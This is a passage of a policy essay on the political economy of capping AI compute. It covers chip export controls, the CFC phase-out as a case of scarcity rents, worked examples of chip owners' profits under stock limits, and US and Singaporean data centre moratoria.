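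US policy on chip sales to China has gone back and forth. After the administration tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, official exports to China paused and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there in return for a quarter of the revenue, and by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to ship it. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May that sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever those companies are. Officials disagreed about whether the earlier rules had left a gap.

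Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, in circumstances that increased fears that China could use Nvidia's chips by renting them in Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). About a week later BIS released the latest rule, which it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written (BIS, 2026). The speed fits Cameron's view that a shock can get a policy past organised opponents if somebody has already written it.

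The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing, or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The exemptions matter politically because they put more of the rule's burden on Chinese customers and foreign cloud companies than on the American hyperscalers, another case of what Melnick calls cost-externalization. Companies based in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres in those five countries if monthly reports are filed (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies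 use to recommend products and posts.

American suppliers also bear some of the cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a second-hand summary. Some of that business may return once data centres have their licences. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster has advised companies to consider raising concerns directly or through trade associations. This is the by-product lobbying Olson described, and it could still loosen the rule.

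These exemptions probably make the rule easier to keep, but they are possible only because the rule restricts who may use chips. A chip that Nvidia can't sell in Malaysia can go to a data centre in Texas. Under a limit on the total stock, the government couldn't make up for a lost sale abroad by allowing another at home.

### What a treaty would ask of states

The countries a treaty needed would depend on which limit it contained. Going by Epoch's mid-2025 list of developers, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on training runs would require the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia to hold back companies they may be proud of. Most other governments could promise to ban such runs without giving up anything they already had, although some might resent losing the chance to catch up.

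Checking compliance with the cap would spread some of the burden more widely. If inspectors had to register every group of more than 16 H100s, as in the MIRI draft, a country with no frontier developer would still have to open its university and company data centres to them. The paperwork and visits would burden a country much less than losing the chips would.

A limit on the stock of chips requires the cooperation of the countries in the chip supply chain. Taiwan would have to restrain TSMC, and the Netherlands would have to restrain ASML. South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips use, would lose sales as well. These governments are few enough to bargain with, and richer countries could compensate them.

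China would be harder to bring in. American hyperscalers own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing and Chinese companies just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad. A freeze at current levels would make that gap permanent, so China would probably ask for room to grow or for the United States to give up chips. Cutting off China's access to Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories might not make it comply, since Huawei can already supply more of China's AI computing than Nvidia does.

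Countries that neither make chips nor own many of them could do little to break a limit, because suppliers could refuse to sell to them. A small group of governments could therefore impose one on everyone else, but the other countries would give up chips without having agreed to the limit, as the middle tier was supposed to do under the Diffusion Rule. If the group wanted their consent, it would have to negotiate how to divide the chips. Shares based on population would favour India, while shares based on existing data centres would favour the United States. BIS avoided that argument by giving every middle-tier country the same cap, which it could do because it wasn't seeking their agreement.

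Even governments with no vote could put pressure on the suppliers. The Netherlands shares a single market with 17 countries that the Diffusion Rule placed in the middle tier. A Dutch government that helped enforce a similar limit would have to defend it to those countries at European summits.

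## How scarcity can turn payers into supporters

A law that restricts the supply of a product usually raises its price, so anyone still allowed to sell it can earn more on each unit. This extra income, called a scarcity rent, can be large. *Political Economy of Quotas* cites an estimate that import quotas transferred over $9 billion to the holders of import rights. Under a chip stock limit, customers would bid up the price of renting computing power, while the cost of running existing chips would stay much the same. Some companies that seem certain to pay for a limit could therefore profit from it and have a reason to support it.

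### Why firms may prefer a quota to a tax

In 1975 the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used scarcity rents to explain why governments usually restricted pollution directly, even though most economists thought they should tax it. Buchanan and Tullock argued that the regulated firms preferred direct limits and had enough political influence to get them.

Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, explain the model, which has many identical firms that can pollute less only by producing less. Competition initially keeps their price equal to their average cost. Suppose each firm produces 10 units at an average cost of $10 and sells them for $10 each. A new rule then limits each firm to 8 units. Because every firm cuts its output, the price rises to, say, $13. Average cost rises to $11 because each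 firm spreads its fixed costs over fewer units. Each firm now earns a profit of $2 a unit, or $16 in total, where it used to earn none.

No firm could have raised the price by cutting output alone, because its rivals would have kept the price down. Olson's farmers had the same problem, and a quota solves it by making everyone cut back at once. A tax that reduced output by the same amount would also push the price to $13, but it would take more than the $16 from each firm, so the firms would lose money until some left the industry.

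The rents last only if newcomers can't enter the industry and bring the price down again. American pollution rules have often helped existing firms in this way by setting stricter standards for new plants than for old ones.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Keohane and colleagues found no conclusive test of whether firms seek such rules. One study found that cotton producers became more valuable after the government announced limits on cotton dust, but a more comprehensive study found the opposite. Yohe noted in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* that economists' preference for taxes was open to doubt when regulators face uncertainty. A government may therefore have good reasons to choose a quota, whatever chip owners prefer. For example, if it believed that more than a certain number of chips would be dangerous, it would want to cap them at that number.

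### Bootleggers and Baptists

When the economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for a federal council in 1976, he expected businesses to oppose the costly ones. Some businesses instead feared that the council would get rid of those regulations. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compares these businesses to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

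In a 1999 article quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), Yandle later argued that social regulation lasts when two very different groups demand it. If he is right, companies that profit from a compute limit might help it last. Campaigners for AI safety would be the Baptists, and chip owners could be the bootleggers. Melnick, however, considers bootleggers junior partners who seldom start a policy and can't sustain it for long after the Baptists lose influence.

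### The phase-out of CFCs

The best-known case involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which had over half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, resisted regulation for more than a decade (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. DuPont also helped set up a lobby of CFC producers and their business customers.

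By then CFCs were becoming a poor business. Consumer pressure and an American ban on most aerosol uses had left producers with too many factories, and prices barely kept up with inflation. DuPont had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they cost more and customers wouldn't switch while they could still buy CFCs. In the early 1980s DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would seriously damage the ozone layer, and the company's environmental manager expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific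 panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carried out the treaty by giving companies free, tradable allowances based on their 1986 output and imports. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), five domestic producers received about 96 percent of the allowances for selling CFCs in the United States: DuPont, with 46 percent, and Allied-Signal, Pennwalt, Kaiser and Racon.

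The EPA estimated that the producers could earn up to $7.2 billion in extra profit as supplies shrank, and feared they would delay substitutes to keep prices high. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported in August 1988 that the agency was considering fees, an auction or compulsory recycling. An environmental lawyer called it "intolerable" that the companies responsible for the damage should profit from the remedy. DuPont said that it expected no windfall and that a charge would slow its work on substitutes.

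The agency kept the free allowances for the time being. They were simple to administer and clearly legal, whereas a court might have struck down an auction, putting American compliance with the treaty at risk. Hembra (1989), testifying for the government's auditors in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, suggested that Congress decide the matter.

Congress did so later that year by passing a tax on CFCs and similar chemicals. The rate for 1990 was $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the product, according to ILSR, an American research group. A producer using all of DuPont's 1988 allowance would have owed up to about $420 million a year. The U.S. Code's *26 USC 4681* set the base rate at $5.35 for 1995, rising by 45 cents each year after that.

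Governments kept the limits and made them stricter. The EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* records that the treaty's members agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000. The United States then moved its deadline up to the end of 1995. The EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995) kept exceptions for essential uses, exports to developing countries and chemicals that companies would destroy or convert into something else.

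The allowance system also lasted longer than the chemicals it first covered. The EPA (2008) proposed allowances for some of the substitutes, which also harm ozone. The EPA (2022) proposed 2024 to 2028 allowances for another group of chemicals under a 2020 law.

### Why DuPont changed sides

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont saw a chance to replace a marginal business with a better one. Its substitutes would probably sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill and money to make them. But DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before customers would pay that much. Keohane and colleagues add that DuPont supported free allowances and opposed an auction, as a company that valued the rents would be expected to do.

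However, profit doesn't explain the timing very well. DuPont already knew of possible substitutes in 1980, when the EPA proposed wider limits, but it fought the proposal. The ozone hole and the threat of strict domestic rules came later. Even in 1987, DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted a complete phase-out within ten. DuPont accepted the Montreal Protocol partly because Congress or the EPA might have imposed something harsher.

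Melnick points out that the producers joined the campaign late and that Congress then taxed away their windfall. The late start is strong evidence that they did not create the policy. The tax is weaker evidence about the producers' motives, because DuPont had changed its position three years earlier and could not have known the tax was coming. Congress also taxed CFCs but not the substitutes DuPont hoped to sell, so the tax may even have helped the substitutes.

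The two accounts are compatible. Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty needed public alarm and scientific evidence as well as a commercial motive. Environmentalists and scientists made some kind of limit likely, and DuPont then found a version it could accept. Chip owners probably won't start a campaign for a compute limit either, but some might join one once a limit looked hard to avoid.

### What chip owners could earn

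A simplified example shows how large the rents could be. Suppose users want 15 million chips at $2 an hour, and each chip costs its owner $1.60 an hour to own and run. The profit is 40 cents per chip per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so if every chip is always in use the owners earn:

15 million × $0.40 × 8,760 = $52.6 billion a year

Now suppose a law holds the stock at 10 million chips. If e is the price elasticity of demand, the new price is $2 × (15/10)^(1/e). With an elasticity of 1, the price rises to $3 and the profit on each chip to $1.40 an hour:

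10 million × $1.40 × 8,760 = $122.6 billion a year

The owners' profit more than doubles even though they have a third fewer chips. Users spend the same total as before and get less computing. The result depends heavily on how easily users can do without the chips.

| Case | Price per hour | Profit per chip per hour | Owners' profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, 15 million chips | $2.00 | $0.40 | $52.6 billion |
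| Limit of 10 million, elasticity 1 | $3.00 | $1.40 | $122.6 billion |
| Limit of 10 million, elasticity 3 | $2.29 | $0.69 | about $60 billion |
| Limit of 10 million, elasticity 6 | $2.14 | $0.54 | about $47 billion |

In this example, owners gain from the limit if the elasticity is below about 4.3. The Federal Trade Commission's staff warned that very price-sensitive demand could eliminate a windfall on CFCs, and that large investments firms could not put to other uses might do so too. A half-finished data centre is such an investment.

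The severity of the limit also matters. With an elasticity of 3, a limit of 2 million chips would raise the price to about $3.91 but reduce the owners' profit to about $41 billion, because they would have so few chips left to rent out. Owners might therefore support a mild limit and fight a severe one. Safety campaigners who accepted their help would have to expect a dispute with them over how many chips the limit should allow.

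Chip makers would lose sales even if owners gained. If chips last four years, makers would sell 3.75 million a year to keep 15 million in service, but only 2.5 million a year to keep 10 million in service. They could recover some of the lost revenue through higher prices, especially if the law gave them the allowances. With an elasticity of 1, each chip would earn an extra dollar an hour, or about $35,000 over four years. A maker such as Nvidia could try to add most of that to the price of a new chip. If it succeeded, owners would gain only until their current chips wore out. Owners would be better able to keep the extra earnings if they received the allowances as rights to possess chips.

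### Why many owners might still object

Unlike DuPont, which could give up CFCs and sell something else, chip owners would have no equivalent product, because a limit counted in H100-equivalents also applies to faster chips. The nearest substitute is software that needs less computing, and wider use of it would tend to reduce the rents on chips. CFCs were also a mature business with thin profits by 1986, and their use was growing by only several percent a year, while demand for AI chips is growing much faster.

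An owner's attitude to the limit would depend on how much it had planned to grow. Suppose the elasticity in the example is 1 and two cloud companies each have 1 million chips when the limit takes effect. One had no plans to expand, so its yearly profit rises from $3.5 billion to $12.3 billion. The other also makes $12.3 billion, but it is worse off because without the limit it would have grown to 4 million chips and earned $14 billion. If every cloud company expects to outgrow the others, they might all oppose a limit that would make them richer as a group.

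Airlines divided in this way in 1986, when American regulators gave existing holders tradable rights to their takeoff and landing slots at four busy airports. Large airlines, which already had most of the slots, supported the plan. Keohane and colleagues report that smaller airlines hoping to expand, such as People's Express, wanted many of the slots to be auctioned or assigned by lottery. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing, would have even less reason to support free allowances for chip owners, since they would be paying the scarcity rents.

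Users might resist limits on AI compute more than they resisted limits on CFCs. CFCs were a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator, so even a large increase in their cost hardly affected buyers. Computing is probably a much larger part of the cost of an AI service.

DuPont's experience might also make chip owners cautious. Electronics companies had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, but they switched to water-based cleaning and other methods instead of waiting for DuPont to develop a replacement. Congress restricted some of DuPont's substitutes in 1990. DuPont had wanted assurances that the treaty would not help its European competitors, and American chip owners would surely ask for the same protection against Chinese competitors.

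### Giving allowances away, selling them or taxing chips

If governments gave away the right to own chips, the companies that received it would keep the rents. In the example with an elasticity of 1, a company would bid up to $1.40 for each hour it could operate a chip, so an auction would transfer most of the rents to the government. A tax of $1.40 an hour would result in the same $3 price and 10 million chips.

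*A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton 2001) shows that taxes, permits and other policies can be equally efficient but distribute the gains and losses differently. Users would pay $3 in all three cases. A company with a free allowance would still charge the full price, because it could otherwise sell the allowance to another company that would. Free allowances would therefore protect universities and small firms only if they received some themselves.

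A tax can miss the intended number of chips if the government misjudges demand. If the government set the tax at $1.40 and the elasticity turned out to be 3, users would rent only about 4.4 million chips. If demand grew faster than expected, they would rent too many. An auction fixes the number of chips and lets bidders set the price, which is partly why the Federal Trade Commission's staff preferred auctions for CFCs.

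Politicians have usually preferred free allowances. When Congress created tradable permits for the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain, less than 3 percent of them went to auction. Stigler, in *Theory of Regulation*, noticed a similar choice in American limits on oil imports. A tariff would have sent the profits to the treasury, but the government gave the industry quotas.

Free allowances also have drawbacks. Joskow and Schmalensee expect decisions about who gets valuable permits to be highly politicised, with companies lobbying for larger shares. Companies might also buy extra chips before a law passed to qualify for more allowances. The EPA avoided some of this by basing allowances on output from 1986, before the treaty existed, and a chip law could likewise use a past date.

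Free allowances would move a chip stock limit towards client politics, in which a few owners gain a lot and many users pay higher prices. That could make the limit easier to pass and harder to repeal, because the owners would lose valuable rights if it ended. But it would not be pure client politics, because chip makers, fast-growing cloud companies and developers that rent their chips could still organise against the limit, and safety campaigners might object to enriching the largest technology companies.

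A government could reduce the windfall by giving owners some of the allowances and auctioning the rest. With an elasticity of 1, owners who received about 43 percent of the allowances for free would earn the same $52.6 billion as without a limit. With an elasticity of 3, they would need about 87 percent to earn as much as without a limit. With an elasticity of 6, even free allowances for every chip would leave them worse off. Legislators would have to guess the elasticity before anyone had seen the new price. Legislators had a similar choice about CFCs well before the Montreal Protocol. *Allocating Chlorofluorocarbon Permits* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981) compared auctions with several ways of giving CFC permits away.

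Owners could not be sure of keeping any rent they received. A later Congress could tax it, as Congress did with CFCs, particularly if users were complaining about their bills. Owners would then have less reason to keep supporting the limit.

### Permits for large training runs

An ordinary run cap creates no comparable rent because every developer may train as many models below the ceiling as it likes, so there is no scarce right to sell. A government could create such a right by issuing a fixed number of permits each year for runs above a threshold. Suppose it issued ten permits for runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and gave them to the companies that had already trained models of that size. A developer expecting a $3 billion profit from such a run might pay up to that amount for a permit.

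Companies with permits would have a reason to defend the system, because it would keep out new competitors. This would bring a run cap closer to client politics too. Developers without permits would probably fight it, and some of them could be as rich as the permit holders. The government would also have to allow ten large runs a year that a simple cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would forbid.

Trading FLOP themselves would be riskier. A kilogram of a given CFC does the same damage to the ozone layer whichever company makes it, so trading allowances does not affect the total harm. But a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP may produce a much more capable model than ten separate runs of 10²⁵. Developers that bought and combined one another's FLOP allowances could stay within the overall total and still train the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent. A law could rule this out by keeping an absolute ceiling on each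 run, but the developers that most wanted to exceed the ceiling would still have a reason to oppose it.

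## Data centre moratoria: a hardware limit with organised supporters

Local residents, like chip owners who profit from scarcity, can gain from a limit on hardware. In 2026 hundreds of American towns and counties stopped companies from building data centres, usually through a temporary ban called a moratorium, because residents wanted to avoid noise, pollution and higher electricity bills. Few of these residents were trying to slow AI progress, but a wide enough moratorium would also limit how many AI chips anyone could run.

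### From buildings to chips

A chip is useless without a building, cooling and electricity. The number in use therefore depends on which is scarcer, the chips or the places to put them:

chips in use = the smaller of (chips available) and (site power ÷ power per chip)

If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, a 50-megawatt data centre can run about 36,000 of them.

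A moratorium restricts only the sites where chips can be installed. Suppose factories supply 5 million chips in a year and new data centres have room for 6 million. A ban that removed room for half a million would not reduce the number of chips installed, because the remaining sites could hold them all. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and suggested that chips could become scarcer than space for them. In that case, a moratorium could delay many buildings without reducing the world's usable computing power.

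Owners can also put faster chips into the buildings they already have. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt, a company can double its computing without a building permit. An ordinary moratorium doesn't prevent this, but a chip stock limit counted in H100-equivalents would.

Like other limits on hardware, a moratorium does not cap the size of training runs. Even a 20-megawatt site, small by current standards, can power about 14,000 H100s, which could complete a run of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at half their peak speed.

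### Why neighbours organise

The people a compute limit might save from dangerous AI are a latent group in Olson's sense. The neighbours of a proposed data centre are much easier to organise. Suppose the data centre will certainly be built unless they campaign against it, and its noise would take $20,000 off the value of each of 200 homes. A $50,000 campaign that halved the chance of construction would be worth $10,000 to each owner. No owner would pay for it alone, but any six could split the bill and come out ahead. Neighbours can also see who turns up to the council meeting.

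Electricity customers are harder to organise because each pays only a little more on each bill. But groups such as Food & Water Watch and Public Citizen already campaign on utilities and pollution.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that residents of rural, urban and suburban areas have formed hundreds of local groups against data centres. Seattle's city council received more than 98,000 emails before voting unanimously in June to freeze large new projects, according to *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, an article by the cooling company Iceotope.

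A town that bans a data centre gets all the quiet and loses very little from slower AI, because one site is a tiny part of the world's computing. Most of the local cost falls on the developer, the landowner who hoped to sell and the builders who wanted the work. Because both these groups and the residents have a lot at stake, a moratorium is closer to Wilson's interest-group politics than a chip stock limit with only diffuse benefits would be.

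Early government action can weaken the developers' side. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found that local and state governments were increasingly acting before anyone had proposed a specific project. At that stage no company has bought land in the area, so none has an investment there to defend.

### The federal bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described it as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill is separate from the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed in September.

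The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres as soon as it became law, including projects already under way. A site would count as an AI data centre if a company used it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had either liquid cooling or the equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

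The bill defines neither "at scale" nor "upgrading". Its definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so an official could reasonably decide that replacing old chips with faster ones counts as upgrading. If so, the bill would close one of the largest gaps in an ordinary moratorium.

The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met three sets of conditions and expressly ended it:

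- The federal government would have to approve AI products as safe and effective before their release.
- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, partly through policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centres would have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, take no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of the communities they affected.

The bill's export section is even broader. It would require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those the bill asks Congress to pass. Probably no country has such laws today. American companies could then neither install many new AI chips at home nor sell them abroad, which would come close to limiting their production. The ban would also apply to the 18 allies that the AI Diffusion Rule had spared.

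Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House, as H.R. 9442, on 24 June. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) named nine original cosponsors. By the end of August the bill had 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, and was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, was not among the sponsors, although he had called for a national moratorium on the day she introduced the bill, according to Siegel's *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (2026).

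### After the midterms

On 17 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, several current and incoming House members called for the bill to pass at a press conference hosted by Food & Water Watch outside the Capitol. The speakers included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair a spending subcommittee. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quoted Pingree on high energy prices, the strain on the power grid, and dirty air and water.

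The bill's supporters will control the committees in the next Congress. But like the Sanders-Casar bill, it will have to be reintroduced in January and could be vetoed.

Supporters of a moratorium also have one Republican ally in the Senate, at least in name. In the week after the election, Josh Hawley of Missouri listed a data centre moratorium among the things his party should do before it lost its majority. VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*, which reposts a Washington Examiner article, described this as a first for a Republican senator. Hawley's spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress guaranteed "no rate increases".

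That is a much easier condition to meet than those in the Sanders bill. Congress could satisfy Hawley with a law on electricity prices that does not regulate the training of AI models.

### Local and state pauses

Counts of moratoria differ. In late July, Brookings reported moratoria in at least 100 localities. A month earlier, Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, had reported more than 300 temporary and permanent bans since 2023, the vast majority from 2026 and concentrated in the Midwest and the South. Iceotope's tracker recorded 42 between 2 June and 29 July, or about five a week.

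According to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction by August. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans that Californian governments had passed or proposed since June. Permanent bans were rarer. Woodford County passed Kentucky's first in September, the same week that eight other jurisdictions approved moratoria (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*).

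States were slower to act. At least 15 had considered a pause by late July, but Collins (2026), in *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*, found in June that state bills were struggling to pass while local campaigns were succeeding. Results varied among the most important state measures.

| State | What the measure would pause or did pause | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
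| Maine | Permits for large data centres | Until November 2027 | The legislature passed it in 2026, but the governor vetoed it |
| New York | Environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | From 14 July 2026, for up to a year | The governor imposed it by executive order |
| Texas | Environmental permits | From 21 September 2026 | Regulators had resumed reviews by 18 November |
| Oregon | Use of state land, then air and water permits | Widened on 9 October 2026, due to end on 1 July 2027 | The state extended an earlier freeze |

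Maine's governor vetoed the moratorium bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support. Organised communities that expect to gain from a particular data centre can therefore block a moratorium, just as others can demand one.

New York's order exempts manufacturing, research, education and health care, according to RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*. The exemptions give some likely opponents, such as universities waiting for new chips, little reason to complain. The order also restricts a lot of planned construction. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* reported that data centres had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to the state's grid.

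New York paused large data centres because of concerns about energy demand, water, air quality and noise, according to ECOS's *New York governor issues first statewide moratorium on large scale data centers*. State officials are using the year to study these effects and write common standards. Once developers can meet those standards, the case for the pause largely disappears, however capable AI models are by then.

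### The Texas pause

The Texas pause was the most important because the state accounts for nearly 30 percent of the data centre capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028. In August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for re-election, ordered an audit of requests to connect to the grid. In September he also paused environmental permit approvals for data centres. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described this as the latest in a series of escalating efforts before the election.

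Permitting continued from the start of the pause. Two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after it began (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency said it was complying with the order (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

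Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. About two weeks after the election, regulators resumed reviewing permits (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026), ending a pause of about eight weeks. Hinojosa campaigned on a moratorium that would last until the legislature protected household bills, ended tax incentives and gave communities a say, so Texas may soon have another pause. Developers therefore have a reason to get their permits approved before she takes office.

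A governor could start this pause, and regulators could end it, without a vote in the legislature. Hinojosa's version would be harder to end if she kept her promise to wait for legislation, but it would still give developers a list of terms to meet.

### How much building has stopped

SemiAnalysis checked the restricted areas project by project and estimated in September that local restrictions covered about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity but would delay only 1.5 gigawatts (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). Most of the projects covered already had legal protection or wouldn't need the paused permit until the moratorium had expired.

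By October the estimate of delayed capacity had risen to 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, all in three projects and excluding the pause in Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That would power about 1.6 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. But 2.3 gigawatts equals only 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027, and the owners can send the chips elsewhere while they wait.

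Wider bans could have a larger effect. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2028, most of which companies haven't started building. Shortly before the election, they looked at 20 candidates for governor in ten states. Nine wanted to pause construction and 11 wanted only to set conditions on it, and both groups were split about equally between the parties. The states where at least one candidate wanted a pause had about 30 gigawatts of the capacity planned for 2028.

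A local moratorium can be easy to pass partly because it has little effect on the industry. Hyperscalers have less reason to fight a county that stops one site than a state that stops dozens. Local bans are therefore weak evidence that governments could pass a national one.

### Jobs, taxes and China

Opponents of moratoria say that data centres bring jobs and tax revenue to places that need them. Supporters answer that most construction workers leave when the building is finished and that governments often give up much of the revenue in tax breaks. Hawley introduced a bill in September against some of these breaks, and Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, has also criticised them. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Marshall would "certainly support" local moratoria because "people in Kansas are on fire".

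A county that receives several million dollars a year in property tax from a data centre may be better off even if the site employs few people, while one that waives the tax may gain little to offset the noise. A national moratorium would treat both alike. The economist Matt Hasan objected to this kind of blanket approach in Newsweek. He accepted that AI companies should pay for the grid equipment they need but called a nationwide halt "economically costly".

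The argument about China matters more in Congress. Brookings says the Sanders bill has made little progress because many legislators fear giving up American leadership in AI. A country that stops building data centres while its rival continues will eventually lose its lead in computing power.

Sanders's supporters can point to the export ban as a partial answer, since it would end sales of American chips to China as well as to allies. The United States is also far enough ahead to pause for some time without losing its lead. But Huawei would keep making chips, and the bill sets no end date for the pause. Its findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to slow down if other countries did. Those statements support an agreement with China more than they support a unilateral pause.

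Some opponents have also blamed the protests on Chinese propaganda. Brookings rejects this explanation because people have real worries about their bills, their water and the environment.

### Singapore's pause

Singapore shows what can happen when a moratorium ends. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it was short of land and wanted to limit carbon emissions. Data centres were using about 7 percent of the country's electricity. But the government also wanted Singapore to remain a regional centre for digital business, so in 2022 it invited companies to apply for a small amount of new capacity if they met strict efficiency standards. In 2023 it chose four applicants, with about 80 megawatts between them. A plan published in 2024 offered at least 300 megawatts more.

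During Singapore's pause, developers turned to the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, which grew into one of the largest data centre markets in the region. Singapore still got much of what it wanted, because a data centre in Johor doesn't use Singapore's land or electricity. The same result would have been a failure for someone trying to limit the world's AI computing, because the data centres were still built.

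American local bans are even easier to avoid, since a developer can move to the next county. A federal moratorium would prevent that, but only the export ban would stop developers from moving abroad. The export ban is also the part of the Sanders bill that local campaigners have the least reason to fight for.

### What happens when the complaints are met

Developers have started to offer neighbours what they want. Barkin and colleagues report that some are promising credits on household electricity bills, and that Amazon and Google have begun to drop the confidentiality agreements that residents resented. A 100-megawatt data centre costs roughly $1 billion excluding chips, so paying the 200 homeowners in the earlier example $20,000 each would add only $4 million, or 0.4 percent. The payment could persuade the homeowners to drop their opposition, but it would not reduce the risk from a model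 trained there.

Some remedies could even speed up the growth of computing. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed the GRID Act, which would require data centres to have their own power source. This would help protect customers from higher bills, and companies that built their own power plants might no longer have to wait for a grid connection.

The coalition may last longer than this suggests, because solving one complaint can create another. In Memphis, xAI powered a data centre with its own turbines. Residents feared the effect on air that was already unhealthy, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company. Each new site also has new neighbours who may object. Some opponents dislike the technology itself or the companies behind it, and bill credits are unlikely to change that. Brookings found that worries about lost jobs and the power of large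 technology companies add to the resistance.

Campaigners for AI safety can try to hold the coalition together by insisting that its demands be met together, as the Sanders bill does. In a piece published by Resilience, an environmental group similarly combined the risk of human extinction with complaints about energy, water and noise. But a later Congress could repeal a statute despite its conditions. If electricity customers had by then got their guarantee and stopped calling their representatives, the remaining supporters would have to defend the safety conditions without them. Safety campaigners would therefore have an uncomfortable incentive to want electricity bills to keep rising.

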